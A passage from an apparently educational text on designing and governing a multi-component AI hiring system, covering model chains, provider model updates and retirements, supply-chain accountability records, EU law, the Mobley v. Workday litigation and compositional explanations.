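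Chains are common even in systems that use only one model. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a question to a company's AI system often passes through five separate model calls: a safety check, a classification of what the user wants, a rewriting of the query, the answer and its formatting. If the same model handles every step, the team has to validate each call again whenever the provider updates that model. A chain saves work when its steps use different models and the company replaces only one of them.

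Splitting the work also makes faults easier to locate. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) argues that separate components confine faults and that a team can strengthen a verifier without affecting the planner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a current example in which one agent plans software, another writes it and a third evaluates the result.

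Separate roles don't guarantee independent judgement, though. If the same model fills all three, the evaluator may overlook the writer's mistakes. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) suggests basing an agent's reasoning on different versions of a model to improve reliability. For Version B, agreement on a ranking between two models from different providers would be better evidence than agreement between outputs of a single model.

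### Answering directly or after a check

A system can send the model's answer straight to the user or hold it until a verifier has checked it against the requirements. The verifier can be a person, another model or an ordinary program. Lu and colleagues favour direct answers, with periodic checks on a sample, for systems that need to be fast and cheap, and a verifier where a wrong answer could do real harm.

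The firm can make this choice separately for each kind of message in Version B. The system can send an offer of three interview times directly, because a candidate who cannot attend will reply, but it holds a rejection for a recruiter to review.

The group warns that a final output is hard to verify all at once and recommends checking it step by step. A recruiter who sees only "rank 14 of 60" has almost nothing to check. Checking is much easier if the system first shows the requirements it took from the vacancy notice, then the CV passages it matched to them, and only then the rank. But this is possible only if the system produces those intermediate results, and newer models make them less and less necessary.

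### The moving boundary

Lu and colleagues use the term "moving boundary" to describe how new models take over tasks that separate components used to do. A new model may replace all of a component or only part of it. In 2023 this was mostly a prediction, but developers now encounter it often.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives an example of a harness component that a newer model made unnecessary. A harness is the software around a model that turns it into an agent, including its tools, its limits and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so they added a component that periodically cleared the text. The component became "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the problem.

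Keeping such components instead of handing their tasks to the model can also make a system noticeably worse. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 45.3% of questions correctly when the harness passed it every tool result in full, and 61.6% when it could filter the results itself.

When a model takes over the work of a separate component, the system may lose the record that component left, which is a problem for responsible AI. Suppose Version B starts with a program that copies each applicant's qualifications into a form and a simple rule that compares the form with the vacancy. For a rejected driver, the log contains the line "forklift licence: not found". The applicant can point out that the licence is on page two of the CV, and the firm can correct the error. A year later, a better model ranks applicants straight from their CVs, and the team deletes both the program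 and the rule. The rankings improve, but the log now holds only a CV and a rank. Staff can ask the model for its reasons, but the system no longer records them separately before the decision.

Anthropic describes a similar loss when an agent acts by typing commands to the operating system. The harness receives a string of text that has the same form whether the agent is listing files or deleting them. A dedicated tool has named fields, such as an email's recipient and text, so the harness can log, replay or block a call, or show it to a user. Anthropic recommends considering dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse.

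A model may even take over safety checks from dedicated tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a second copy of Claude judges whether each command is safe. Anthropic says this can reduce the need for dedicated tools, but advises using it only where users trust the general direction of the task.

Anthropic suggests that teams regularly ask "what can I stop doing?" and remove the parts of the harness they no longer need. This works well for components that compensate for a model's weakness, like the one that cleared the text, but not for an approval gate or the step that removes health details from CVs. Those exist partly so that someone outside the engineering team can confirm that they ran, and that reason still holds when the model improves. The firm could require the owner named in its table of requirements to agree before anyone deletes such a component.

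### Microkernels and adapters

Lu and colleagues propose two older patterns from software engineering as remedies. A microkernel is a small, stable core surrounded by replaceable components, each responsible for one narrow task. When a model takes over one of these tasks, the team changes only that component. An adapter translates between two parts that expect different formats. For example, it might turn a call to an old component into a text prompt for the model that replaced it.

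For Version B, the core could hold the permissions, the log and the approval gate, with the CV reader, the ranker and the letter writer attached to it. When a better model makes the CV reader unnecessary, the team removes the reader but keeps the form it filled in. An adapter prompts the model to complete the form before ranking anyone, so the log still contains the line about the forklift licence. An applicant can still use that entry to correct a mistake, but because it is now the model's own statement, it doesn't guarantee that the ranking relied on the form.

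The smaller components in these patterns have to exchange more messages, and people find it harder to understand how they work together. The group admits that this can reduce maintainability, which the patterns are meant to protect.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial product whose design is close to a microkernel. The engineers first put the whole agent in one container, an isolated software environment. If the container failed, the session record was lost. From outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a network fault, and staff could not easily look inside because the container often held users' data. The engineers then split the agent into a session log, a harness and a workspace for running code, with fixed interfaces between them. A crashed harness can now restart from the log. The design also keeps passwords out of the workspace, so an attacker who takes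 control of the generated code cannot reach them.

The split also cut the median wait for the first output by about 60%, because the system no longer prepared a workspace for sessions that might never need one. The company was reporting on its own product and gave no comparable figures for safety. Still, the result shows that separating components does not always slow a system down.

### The 2023 forecast and the systems of 2026

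In December 2023, Lu and colleagues expected that within five years a typical AI system would contain one foundation model that connected a few specialised models and many ordinary software components. After ten years, they thought, most of those components would be gone, leaving either a short chain of foundation models or one enormous model that needed almost no other components.

Three years later, the five-year forecast looks about right, at least for programming agents, whose construction has been studied most closely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such agents, around four million lines in total. In each, a model chooses the actions, and a conventional program around it handles tools, memory, permissions and recovery from errors. Some components have disappeared. The 2023 architecture includes a vector database, which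 finds documents by similarity of meaning, but all eleven agents search code with ordinary text search and similar tools instead.

There is little sign so far that the ten-year forecast is coming true. The smallest agent in the study has about 100 lines of code, and its scores on a standard programming test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the authors' view that the extra code in large systems mostly provides safety, recovery, cost control and room for extension rather than skill at the task. Models seem to have absorbed the task work much faster than they have absorbed the controls. The study also found that, over one quarter of 2026, developers were moving rules about behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration settings, which is the opposite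 of absorption.

The forecast missed that a provider's service, as well as the model, can take over components from the deployer. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, customers who use Anthropic's managed agents remain responsible for the product, the task and the specialist knowledge. Anthropic runs the agent's loop and manages credentials, session records and monitoring. If the firm ran Version B this way, the provider would hold the session records, so the firm should keep its own copy of every approval.

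### When the provider changes the model

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that a provider can update a hosted model's weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address that receives the deployer's requests. The deployer may then see lower accuracy, new refusals or output that its other programs can no longer read. The paper cites 2023 measurements in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in three months. The model may not have become worse at programming, since one stray line of text around the code can stop it from running.

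The usual defence is version pinning. Providers often offer a model under both an alias, such as gpt-4o, which can point to a newer version at any time, and a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which refers to one fixed snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes using a bare alias as a design fault because nobody can later tell which version produced a result.

Pinning works only as long as the provider keeps serving the snapshot. In May 2025 Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported that the update appeared to have disabled the settings developers use to adjust Gemini's safety filters. Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, was building a platform for victims of sexual violence, and it stopped working properly because the model now refused material on that subject. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *You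 Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, one participant complained that Google had redirected a model name containing the date 03-25 to a newer model without notice, but conceded that the terms for preview models technically allowed this.

The account comes from affected developers, but it illustrates two limits of pinning. A dated model name is only as reliable as the provider's terms. Developers configured the safety filter but Google ran it, so Google could change what their settings did. Version B could fail in the same way. An applicant's letter might explain a gap in employment by describing an abusive partner. If a stricter filter then blocks the letter, the applicant's summary will lack the explanation, although nobody at the firm has changed anything.

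Providers also retire snapshots within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance*. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, but OpenAI and Google can retire preview models with two weeks' notice.

Kim examined what developers do when a provider retires a model they use. Kim matched 5,139 of 22,555 code changes in public GitHub projects to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and corrected the results for false matches. An estimated 82% of the switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Among the late switches that human reviewers confirmed, 40% repaired a failure, while 45% looked like planned changes and mentioned no failure. Some of the applications were probably not in active use.

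Longer notice seems to reduce late switches. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, 13% of the switches came late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. But moving off the Assistants API required a rewrite, which may also have made people plan ahead.

The worst failures may be the ones a program hides from its users, which happened in about 8% of the confirmed switches. One app for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If Version B handled errors like this, it might give every applicant the same middling score, and a recruiter could take a while to notice.

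Kim concludes that an adapter layer between the application and the provider makes the repair smaller but no more timely. The data support the claim about timing, since 70% of the projects that already had a layer switched late, compared with 72% of those without one. The evidence on size is less clear. Projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines of code, compared with 8 for projects without one, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have a layer. Moving fine-tuned applications required the most added code, with a median of 693 lines, although only 62 changes fell into this group.

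A firm can be sure of keeping a model version only if it holds a copy of the weights on its own computers, but it then has to find and fix the model's faults itself. With a hosted model, the firm can pin a version, record its retirement date and treat its replacement as a new release. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes gates that block an update until it meets set standards. The old version has to keep running during the tests, so the gates cannot help when a provider swaps the model without warning.

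### How well the architectures have been tested

Lu and colleagues evaluated their architecture by mapping one real system onto it, a GPT-4 chatbot from their own organisation that helps scientists assess the risks of AI projects. The chatbot rejects irrelevant questions, retrieves documents, records conversations and lets a human expert edit its answers. Each of these functions had a place in the architecture diagram, and they concluded that the architecture was complete and usable.

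The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. One successful mapping shows that the diagram can accommodate one chatbot, which the group probably built with similar ideas in mind. The team was still building the chatbot's registry of bills of materials. The evaluation also doesn't describe a microkernel, an adapter or a change of model, so it did not test the proposed remedies for the moving boundary.

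*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) derived a reference architecture from the source code of five programming agents, traced each subsystem to particular files and left out components that only one agent had. This method gives better evidence of what real systems contain, but the components they share are not necessarily good design. In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) object that architectures like Lu's collect observed components without a theory of why they interact as they do. They derive theirs from systems theory, but support it only with a qualitative study of one well-known agent design.

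In October 2026, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, went a step further and built a working prototype. Their architecture has ten areas of responsibility, including access control, coordination, model access, stored knowledge and actions. Four rules keep certain responsibilities apart:

- The part that decides to request an action does not authorise or carry it out.
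- Working notes for the current task stay separate from knowledge that the system will reuse.
- Permission to enter the system does not include permission to use every resource in it.
- Each part keeps the authoritative record of its own work, and a central service only links the records.

The prototype answers questions about the carbon emissions of an investment portfolio and checks proposed trades against a fund's rules. A language model chooses each next step and writes the answer, and conventional software does everything else. One check requires every number in an answer to appear in the request or in a result from another component. The team ran seven questions three times each, and the check sent back four drafts that contained figures the model had calculated itself.

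Yu and colleagues then tried to break their own rules. They sent a request with a forged login, which the system rejected at the point of entry. They also submitted a trade that exceeded the fund's limits and tried to approve it as the submitter, but the system accepted approval only from a compliance officer. The first three rules held in every test. They could only partly test the fourth because the prototype had no central service to link the records.

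These results are better evidence than a mapping, since a badly enforced boundary could have failed the probes. But the team designed the prototype around the boundaries, and acknowledges that the probes show the boundaries are enforceable, not that they are better than other ways of dividing the work. The team also mapped an "independently published" agent architecture onto its own and found that everything fitted. That architecture came from *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, whose first two authors, Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu, also co-wrote the new paper. Lu and colleagues had checked the earlier architecture only by mapping two published agents onto it.

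Yu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing work between components adds overhead, and report that one question about a portfolio of four companies took 27 exchanges between components. They therefore advise physical separation only where parts need different credentials, levels of trust, scaling or rates of change. In Version B, the email tool qualifies for separation because it can send a rejection that can't be taken back. The components that write prompts and format answers can share a server.

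## Making accountability traceable across several organisations

When Version B rejects a candidate, companies other than the provider and the deployer may have contributed. Data suppliers gave or sold the provider the text used to train its model, and a job board may pass applications to the firm. Tool suppliers sell parts such as the CV parser, a program that turns an uploaded file into plain text.

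When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that most work on this problem still assumes a single organisation, whereas companies now build products from services that other companies own and control. They mention exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. A student wrongly flagged by such software would complain to the university, which would ask the software company, and the student might never learn that Amazon was involved.

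Cobbe and her co-authors use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along such a chain. A company knows its direct suppliers and customers but may understand little about companies one or two steps further away. The view towards customers is also limited because providers of AI services make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend.

According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt and see only that one. Suppose the firm buys its letter-writing system from a software company that has added the instruction "keep every letter under 80 words". The firm may wonder why its rejection letters never give reasons and find nothing wrong in its own prompt, because it cannot see the word limit.

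### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe these relationships with a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows:

G = (V, E)

V is the set of components, such as models and datasets. E is the set of arrows, and an arrow runs from u to v if v is made directly from u. In that case u is a parent of v, and anything further back along the arrows is an ancestor. The process that produces v from its parents is hᵥ. In one of their examples, a program that reads scanned pages feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model that predicts a job candidate's quality, which feeds the hiring tool that recruiters see.

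Hopkins and colleagues use the graph to define several problems precisely. In one, the owner of v knows only the ancestors within m steps and cannot see any interaction between ancestors further back. For example, the firm might rank candidates with models from two different providers and treat agreement between them as a good sign. If both providers trained on text generated by the same third model, the two rankings may share its mistakes. With m = 1, the firm sees two separate suppliers and has no reason to doubt the agreement.

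The second problem is a change that no downstream party can reverse. It exists when some change to the ancestors within m steps makes v behave differently and no choice of hᵥ restores the old behaviour. If an update makes the scanning program skip the second page of every CV, no adjustment to the text extractor can recover a forklift licence listed there. The firm has to get the scanning program fixed or replace it. The developer of the victim-support platform was in a similar position when Google changed how its safety filter worked.

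The graph also shows why the final output is poor evidence of where a fault lies, because different combinations of processes h can produce exactly the same behaviour at v. For example, a low rank looks the same whether the parser lost the licence or the prompt told the model to ignore licences. The firm can tell these two cases apart if it records what passes along each arrow. It cannot use such records to separate the effects of datasets that a provider used to train one model, because nothing passes between the datasets when the model answers.

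These definitions don't show how often each problem occurs. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) measured some features of the network itself, with organisations as the points. They started from 36 providers of foundation models and ran automated searches for each month from November 2022. A language model then extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The result contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appear in fewer than three entries.

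The researchers describe the structure as a network rather than a chain, because partnerships run both ways and some links form loops. For example, user data helps improve the models that users rely on. The stricter filter removes more than half of the organisations, which suggests that public documents contain very little about most of the companies. The map also omits private deals and is densest around the large model providers where the search began. A firm could use it to look up who supplies its parser company, but a missing link would not prove that two companies do no business with each other.

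### Records that survive a company boundary

Since no company can see the whole network, each has to keep records that others can later combine. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, and records *about* it, such as its specifications, test criteria and risk assessments. An investigator needs both kinds to compare what should have happened with what did.

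The main record from the system is the trace, the time-stamped record behind one result. For Version B, each step of a trace should contain:

- a request number that every component repeats, including outside suppliers if their services allow it
- the time, the component and its version
- what the component received and what it returned
- for a model call, the model name that the firm requested, the name that came back and the settings
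- for retrieval, the identifier and version of each document
- the result of each check, and the name of anyone who approved or overrode it

A trace is weak evidence if the firm can quietly edit it after a complaint. Tamper-evident storage makes such edits detectable. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any record into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each new fingerprint also includes the previous one:

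hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record i and hᵢ is its fingerprint. If someone edits record 40 out of 2,000, fingerprints 40 to 2,000 no longer match. The firm could recompute all of them to hide the edit, so every night it has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. The recomputed fingerprint would then differ from the auditor's copy.

The AI bill of materials records the origin and version of each model, dataset and tool in the system. For a hosted model, the entry for training data may contain little more than a link to the provider's summary. The list also goes out of date quickly because the companies in a supply chain and the data flowing between them keep changing, as Cobbe and colleagues point out.

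The co-versioning registry has to link different parts than in Version A: the system prompt, the model name, the document store, the parser and the guardrail settings. The trace can then store one registry number instead of repeating the full configuration for every applicant.

Each control also needs a named owner, as in the firm's table of requirements. For a bought-in part, the firm should name one of its own staff and a contact at the supplier. Software cannot work out the owner afterwards. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols for agents can establish that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it.

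| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | What each recorded component received and returned, and when | Why the model gave that answer, or what happened inside a supplier's service |
| Tamper-evident storage | That nobody altered a record after an outsider received the fingerprint | That the record was true or complete when the system wrote it |
| AI bill of materials | Which parts and suppliers the firm believed it was using | That a supplier's description is correct |
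| Co-versioning registry | Which prompt, documents, parser and model name belonged together on a given day | That the model behind the name stayed the same |
| Named owner | Who has to answer for a control | That this person knew enough, or had enough authority, to fix it |

### A candidate disputes a rejection

Suppose Version B ranks an applicant 41st of 60 for the warehouse job, and a recruiter approves the rejection letter. The applicant complains, pointing out that the second page of the CV lists a forklift licence. The firm has four possible causes to investigate.

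| Possible cause | Records the firm can keep | Records a supplier holds |
|---|---|---|
| The CV parser lost part of the file | Original file, extracted text, parser version | Parser company: list of changes and known faults |
| Retrieval fetched the wrong job criteria | Identifier and version of the notice, history of the document store | None, if the firm runs the store itself |
| The firm's prompt misdirected the model | Each version of the prompt, with its author and date | Model provider: any instructions it adds |
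| The provider updated the model | Model name requested and returned, results of a fixed set of test applications | Model provider: weights, update history, filter settings and its own logs |

Staff begin with the easiest comparison and put the original CV beside the extracted text. The text stops at the end of page one, so the parser is at fault. In the trace, they also find that retrieval fetched last year's notice, which required a forklift licence, while this year's lists one only as an advantage. The prompt has not changed since the firm last tested it.

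To find out which fault mattered, staff rerun the ranking with one correction at a time. They repeat each version twenty times because the model's answers vary. The typical ranks might be:

| | Last year's notice | This year's notice |
|---|---|---|
| CV with page two missing | 41 | 14 |
| Complete CV | 9 | 8 |

If recruiters interview the top twenty, correcting either fault would have been enough to prevent the harm. The parser company is responsible for one fault and the firm for the other, and each could truthfully say that its own mistake alone would have done no harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of risk, which arises when several companies' technologies interact and may appear only once someone uses the complete system.

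The reruns work only if the provider still serves the same model. If the provider has retired that version, the firm can test the successor, but the result may not apply to the ranking the firm is investigating.

A model update is the hardest cause to establish because the provider holds the decisive records. The firm can rerun a fixed set of invented applications every week. If their ranks shift sharply from one week to the next and the registry contains no change on the firm's side, the provider's service is the most likely cause. The firm still cannot tell whether the provider changed the weights, a filter or a hidden instruction. It needs a contract that entitles it to notice of changes and to the provider's logs for a given request number.

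Even complete records from every company would show only that the model received a CV without a licence and ranked the candidate 41st, not why it ranked the candidate 41st rather than 25th. Reed and colleagues warn that a model asked to explain its reasons will produce a plausible account that may not be true. Hopkins and colleagues also found that explanations become less faithful as a supply chain gets longer or wider.

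Once the firm knows the cause, it has to decide what to do for the candidate. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses: stopping the harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it from recurring. The firm can withdraw the rejection, rank the candidate again and offer compensation on its own. Preventing a repeat depends partly on the parser company, which may have hundreds of other customers who don't know that their CVs are missing the same pages.

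### What it costs to keep the records

Storage is cheap for a text system of this size. Even at one megabyte per application, 2,000 applications a month produce only two gigabytes of traces. People's time costs more. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive recording, which the software does automatically, from active recording, in which someone types in what the software cannot capture. A recruiter's reason for overruling the ranking has to be recorded actively, and those reasons are often the most useful part of the file.

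Active recording can change the work it is meant to document. Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for when an organisation reshapes its processes to produce suitable records and its staff change their behaviour in response. In their survey of 100 practitioners, they found evidence that employees resist such practices, and that there are tensions between what organisations want to record for themselves and what outsiders require. If Version B requires recruiters to write a paragraph when they overrule a ranking but nothing when they accept one, a busy recruiter has a reason to accept. The log would then show recruiters agreeing with the system more often, even though the ranking had not improved.

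Traces create privacy risks that are easy to overlook. A guardrail might remove a mention of a candidate's diabetes from the CV before ranking, while the trace stores the guardrail's input with the mention still in it. Engineers who were never supposed to see applications may be able to read that second copy. Traces also record when each recruiter worked and how long each approval took, so a manager could use them to monitor staff.

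The firm can reduce both risks by storing each CV once, under strict access rules, and putting only a reference and a fingerprint in the trace. When the firm deletes the CV, the hash chain stays intact, but the firm can no longer rerun that ranking. The limits on keeping personal data therefore also limit how long it can investigate a complaint. Version numbers, document identifiers and check results contain much less about the candidate and can usually be kept longer.

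A firm that cannot afford everything should therefore start with the passive fields. Keeping a record of which applications an AI feature scored costs almost nothing, and the lack of such a record has become a major dispute in the Workday litigation.

### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" differently. As Reed and colleagues explain, it calls the developer of an AI system its provider and the organisation that uses the system its deployer. A firm that assembles Version B and puts it into service under its own name is therefore probably both. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

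The Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on such a system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Renaming a general chatbot "candidate ranker" and using it to select applicants can be enough. The article also requires the system's provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. Free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose models.

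Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. This rule covers Version B's own traces but not the logs on the model provider's computers. The model provider must instead give documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. That documentation helps the firm choose a model, but it doesn't show what happened to a particular CV.

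The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For recruitment systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. A firm should therefore confirm the date in force before making plans.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers harm from defective products, now including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, and can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. If a company fails to produce evidence ordered by a court, the court presumes the product was defective. According to Blycha and colleagues, the test for a defect also takes account of foreseeable use and a product's ability to keep learning after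 release.

These rules on evidence would help the rejected candidate, but the Directive provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or a lost salary does not qualify by itself. The candidate would have to rely on employment, equality or data protection law, which mostly holds the employer responsible.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case on how to divide these duties is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor.

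In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Workday proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) bases this on what the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday, whose tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither is the company whose email service delivers the rejection.

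The judge, Rita Lin, also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers who buy it don't. Workday's lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that the law covers agents to close this gap. She still dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, and rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. At this stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so it did not find that the software discriminates.

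The ruling of 22 June 2026 also let the claim about gaps in employment continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the ruling went further under California law, allowing Workday to be held directly liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable. In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Workday said the claims are false.

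On this reasoning, a company that sold a finished Version B would be in much the same position as Workday. The position of the underlying model's provider is less clear. Like the email company, it sells a service for almost any text, but its model does the ranking. The court has not had to decide how to treat such a provider.

The dispute over evidence illustrates the accountability horizon. The plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contract, each customer owns its content, so the court found in May 2026 that Workday did not control the data and could not be forced to produce it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some of the outside companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday instead. The court encouraged the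 parties to resolve the matter together.

It also let Workday withhold its bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An outsider may therefore be unable to obtain a record even when it exists and is exactly the one they need. Workday did have to hand over its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire staff.

In May 2025 the court had provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a group. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* says the judge saw a common policy in the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined. In November 2026, Bot Mutiny reports, Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI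 features scored their applications. It also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they obtained does not include it.

Workday also argued that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence of fairness, since it relies on the plaintiffs' own accounts and most applicants for any job are rejected. But the argument about scoring is hard to answer without records. If the system had recorded which features processed each application, the court could quickly determine who belongs in the group.

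### Whether users should answer for the tools they choose

One view is that an organisation using an AI system should answer for whatever the system does, as it would for an employee or a machine. The organisation chose the system, benefits from it, and is often the only company the affected person can identify. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024 when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Such a strict rule also gives firms a reason to test a product before they buy it.

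Reed and colleagues reply that the law has never made people answerable for every failure of an agent or a machine. Liability usually depends on whether a person could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took. The user of an AI system may not know about a risk because a supplier kept it confidential or had not noticed it either. Reed and colleagues therefore want each company's duties to depend on its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The user would remain primarily responsible, but developers and integrators would share some of the responsibility. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

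Blycha and colleagues weaken the argument that a harm was unforeseeable. In the common-law cases they cite, a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Any employer can now foresee that a ranking tool might reject people unfairly, even an employer that could not have predicted that a parser would drop page two.

The two positions conflict less if the law separates who answers to the candidate from who finally pays. There is a strong case for making the employer, as the system's user, answer to the candidate, who cannot be expected to trace a supply chain that the employer itself cannot see. The final cost is better allocated according to what each organisation knew and controlled, because the parser company has little reason to fix a fault if the employer bears the whole cost.

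The employer could then recover its losses from the supplier, but only if it can prove where the fault lay. AI services usually come with standard contracts, at least for smaller customers, so a firm with 2,000 applications a month has little chance of negotiating access to a large provider's logs. Without a legal right to those logs, the employer could be left paying for the effects of a model update that it cannot prove took place.

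## Building in transparency when the model cannot be inspected

An employer that cannot get a provider's logs may still have to tell a rejected candidate why Version B ranked them 41st. Explaining one result is only part of transparency, because different people need to know different things about the system:

- A rejected candidate needs to know which facts lowered the ranking and what would have changed it.
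- The firm and its auditor need documentation of the model, including its training data, test results and standing instructions.
- Anyone who exchanges messages with the system needs to know that it is software and which part of the decision it handled.

Each need requires a separate component or document. A rejected candidate cannot learn the reason for the rejection from a "we use AI" notice or a hundred-page report on the model.

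### Explaining a result that passes through several suppliers

Version A's explanations came from LIME and SHAP, which only require running the model many times. This is also possible with a hosted model, though the calls cost money. Explaining a score this way is harder when models from several companies contribute to it.

Hopkins and colleagues studied this problem using local linear explanations, the kind that LIME produces. Suppose a model g turns an applicant's details z into a score. A local linear explanation is the set of weights W that best predicts how the score moves when the details change a little. In symbols, W minimises the average of

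‖g(z + s) − g(z) − W·s‖²

where s is a small random change, no larger than a chosen radius δ. If the weight on experience is 0.10, each extra year adds about 0.10 to the score for people similar to this applicant. The weight may be quite wrong for someone with a very different CV.

In their case study, an employer has to explain the decisions of a hiring tool that it built partly from other companies' services. The tool's score is

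f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

where x is the applicant's data, f₁ to fₙ are the suppliers' models and h is the employer's own model. Fitting an explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries to each model. Hopkins and colleagues therefore assume that the employer will not probe the suppliers' models itself and will ask each supplier to explain its own part.

The employer then combines the answers with the chain rule from calculus. It multiplies the effects along each path and adds up the paths:

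Ê(f) = Σⱼ Ê(h)ⱼ · Ê(fⱼ)

The hats mark estimates. For example, a supplier might report that each year of experience adds 0.20 to its skills rating, while the employer finds that each point of that rating adds 0.50 to the final score. A year of experience then adds 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 to the final score.

Estimates contain errors, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If both companies overestimate by 20%, the employer calculates 0.60 × 0.24 = 0.144, which is 44% too high. Hopkins and colleagues prove a general version for d models in a line, where each model's explanation has a random error that averages zero. The expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

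aᵈ⁻¹ · e + b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ⁻²)

Here e is the error in the explanation from the most distant supplier, and a and b depend on how noisy the explanations are and how strong the effects are. With a = 2, b = 1 and e = 1, the bound is 3 for two models and 31 for five. It grows exponentially with the length of the chain when a is greater than 1. The proof also shows that the bound is tight, so a better proof alone would not lower it.

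The researchers then ran a simulation with small neural networks. They varied the length of the chain and the number of suppliers feeding each model, and described each case with 12 invented features. In each of 50 trials, they compared the combined explanations for 100 cases with explanations calculated with access to the whole system. The two diverged more as the chain grew longer or more suppliers fed each model.

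Another test measured how far a person would have to move in the direction each explanation indicated before the decision reversed. The combined explanation consistently required people to change more. In hiring, this could mean a candidate spends three years gaining experience when a short course would have been enough.

The networks had only three layers, learned from synthetic data, and were not language models. Hopkins and colleagues note that they could have used untrained networks, because only the accuracy of the explanations mattered. That is reasonable for studying how errors build up, but the results don't show how large the errors would be in Version B. The method also suits numbers better than text, because text can state facts that don't change in small steps, such as whether someone holds a forklift licence.

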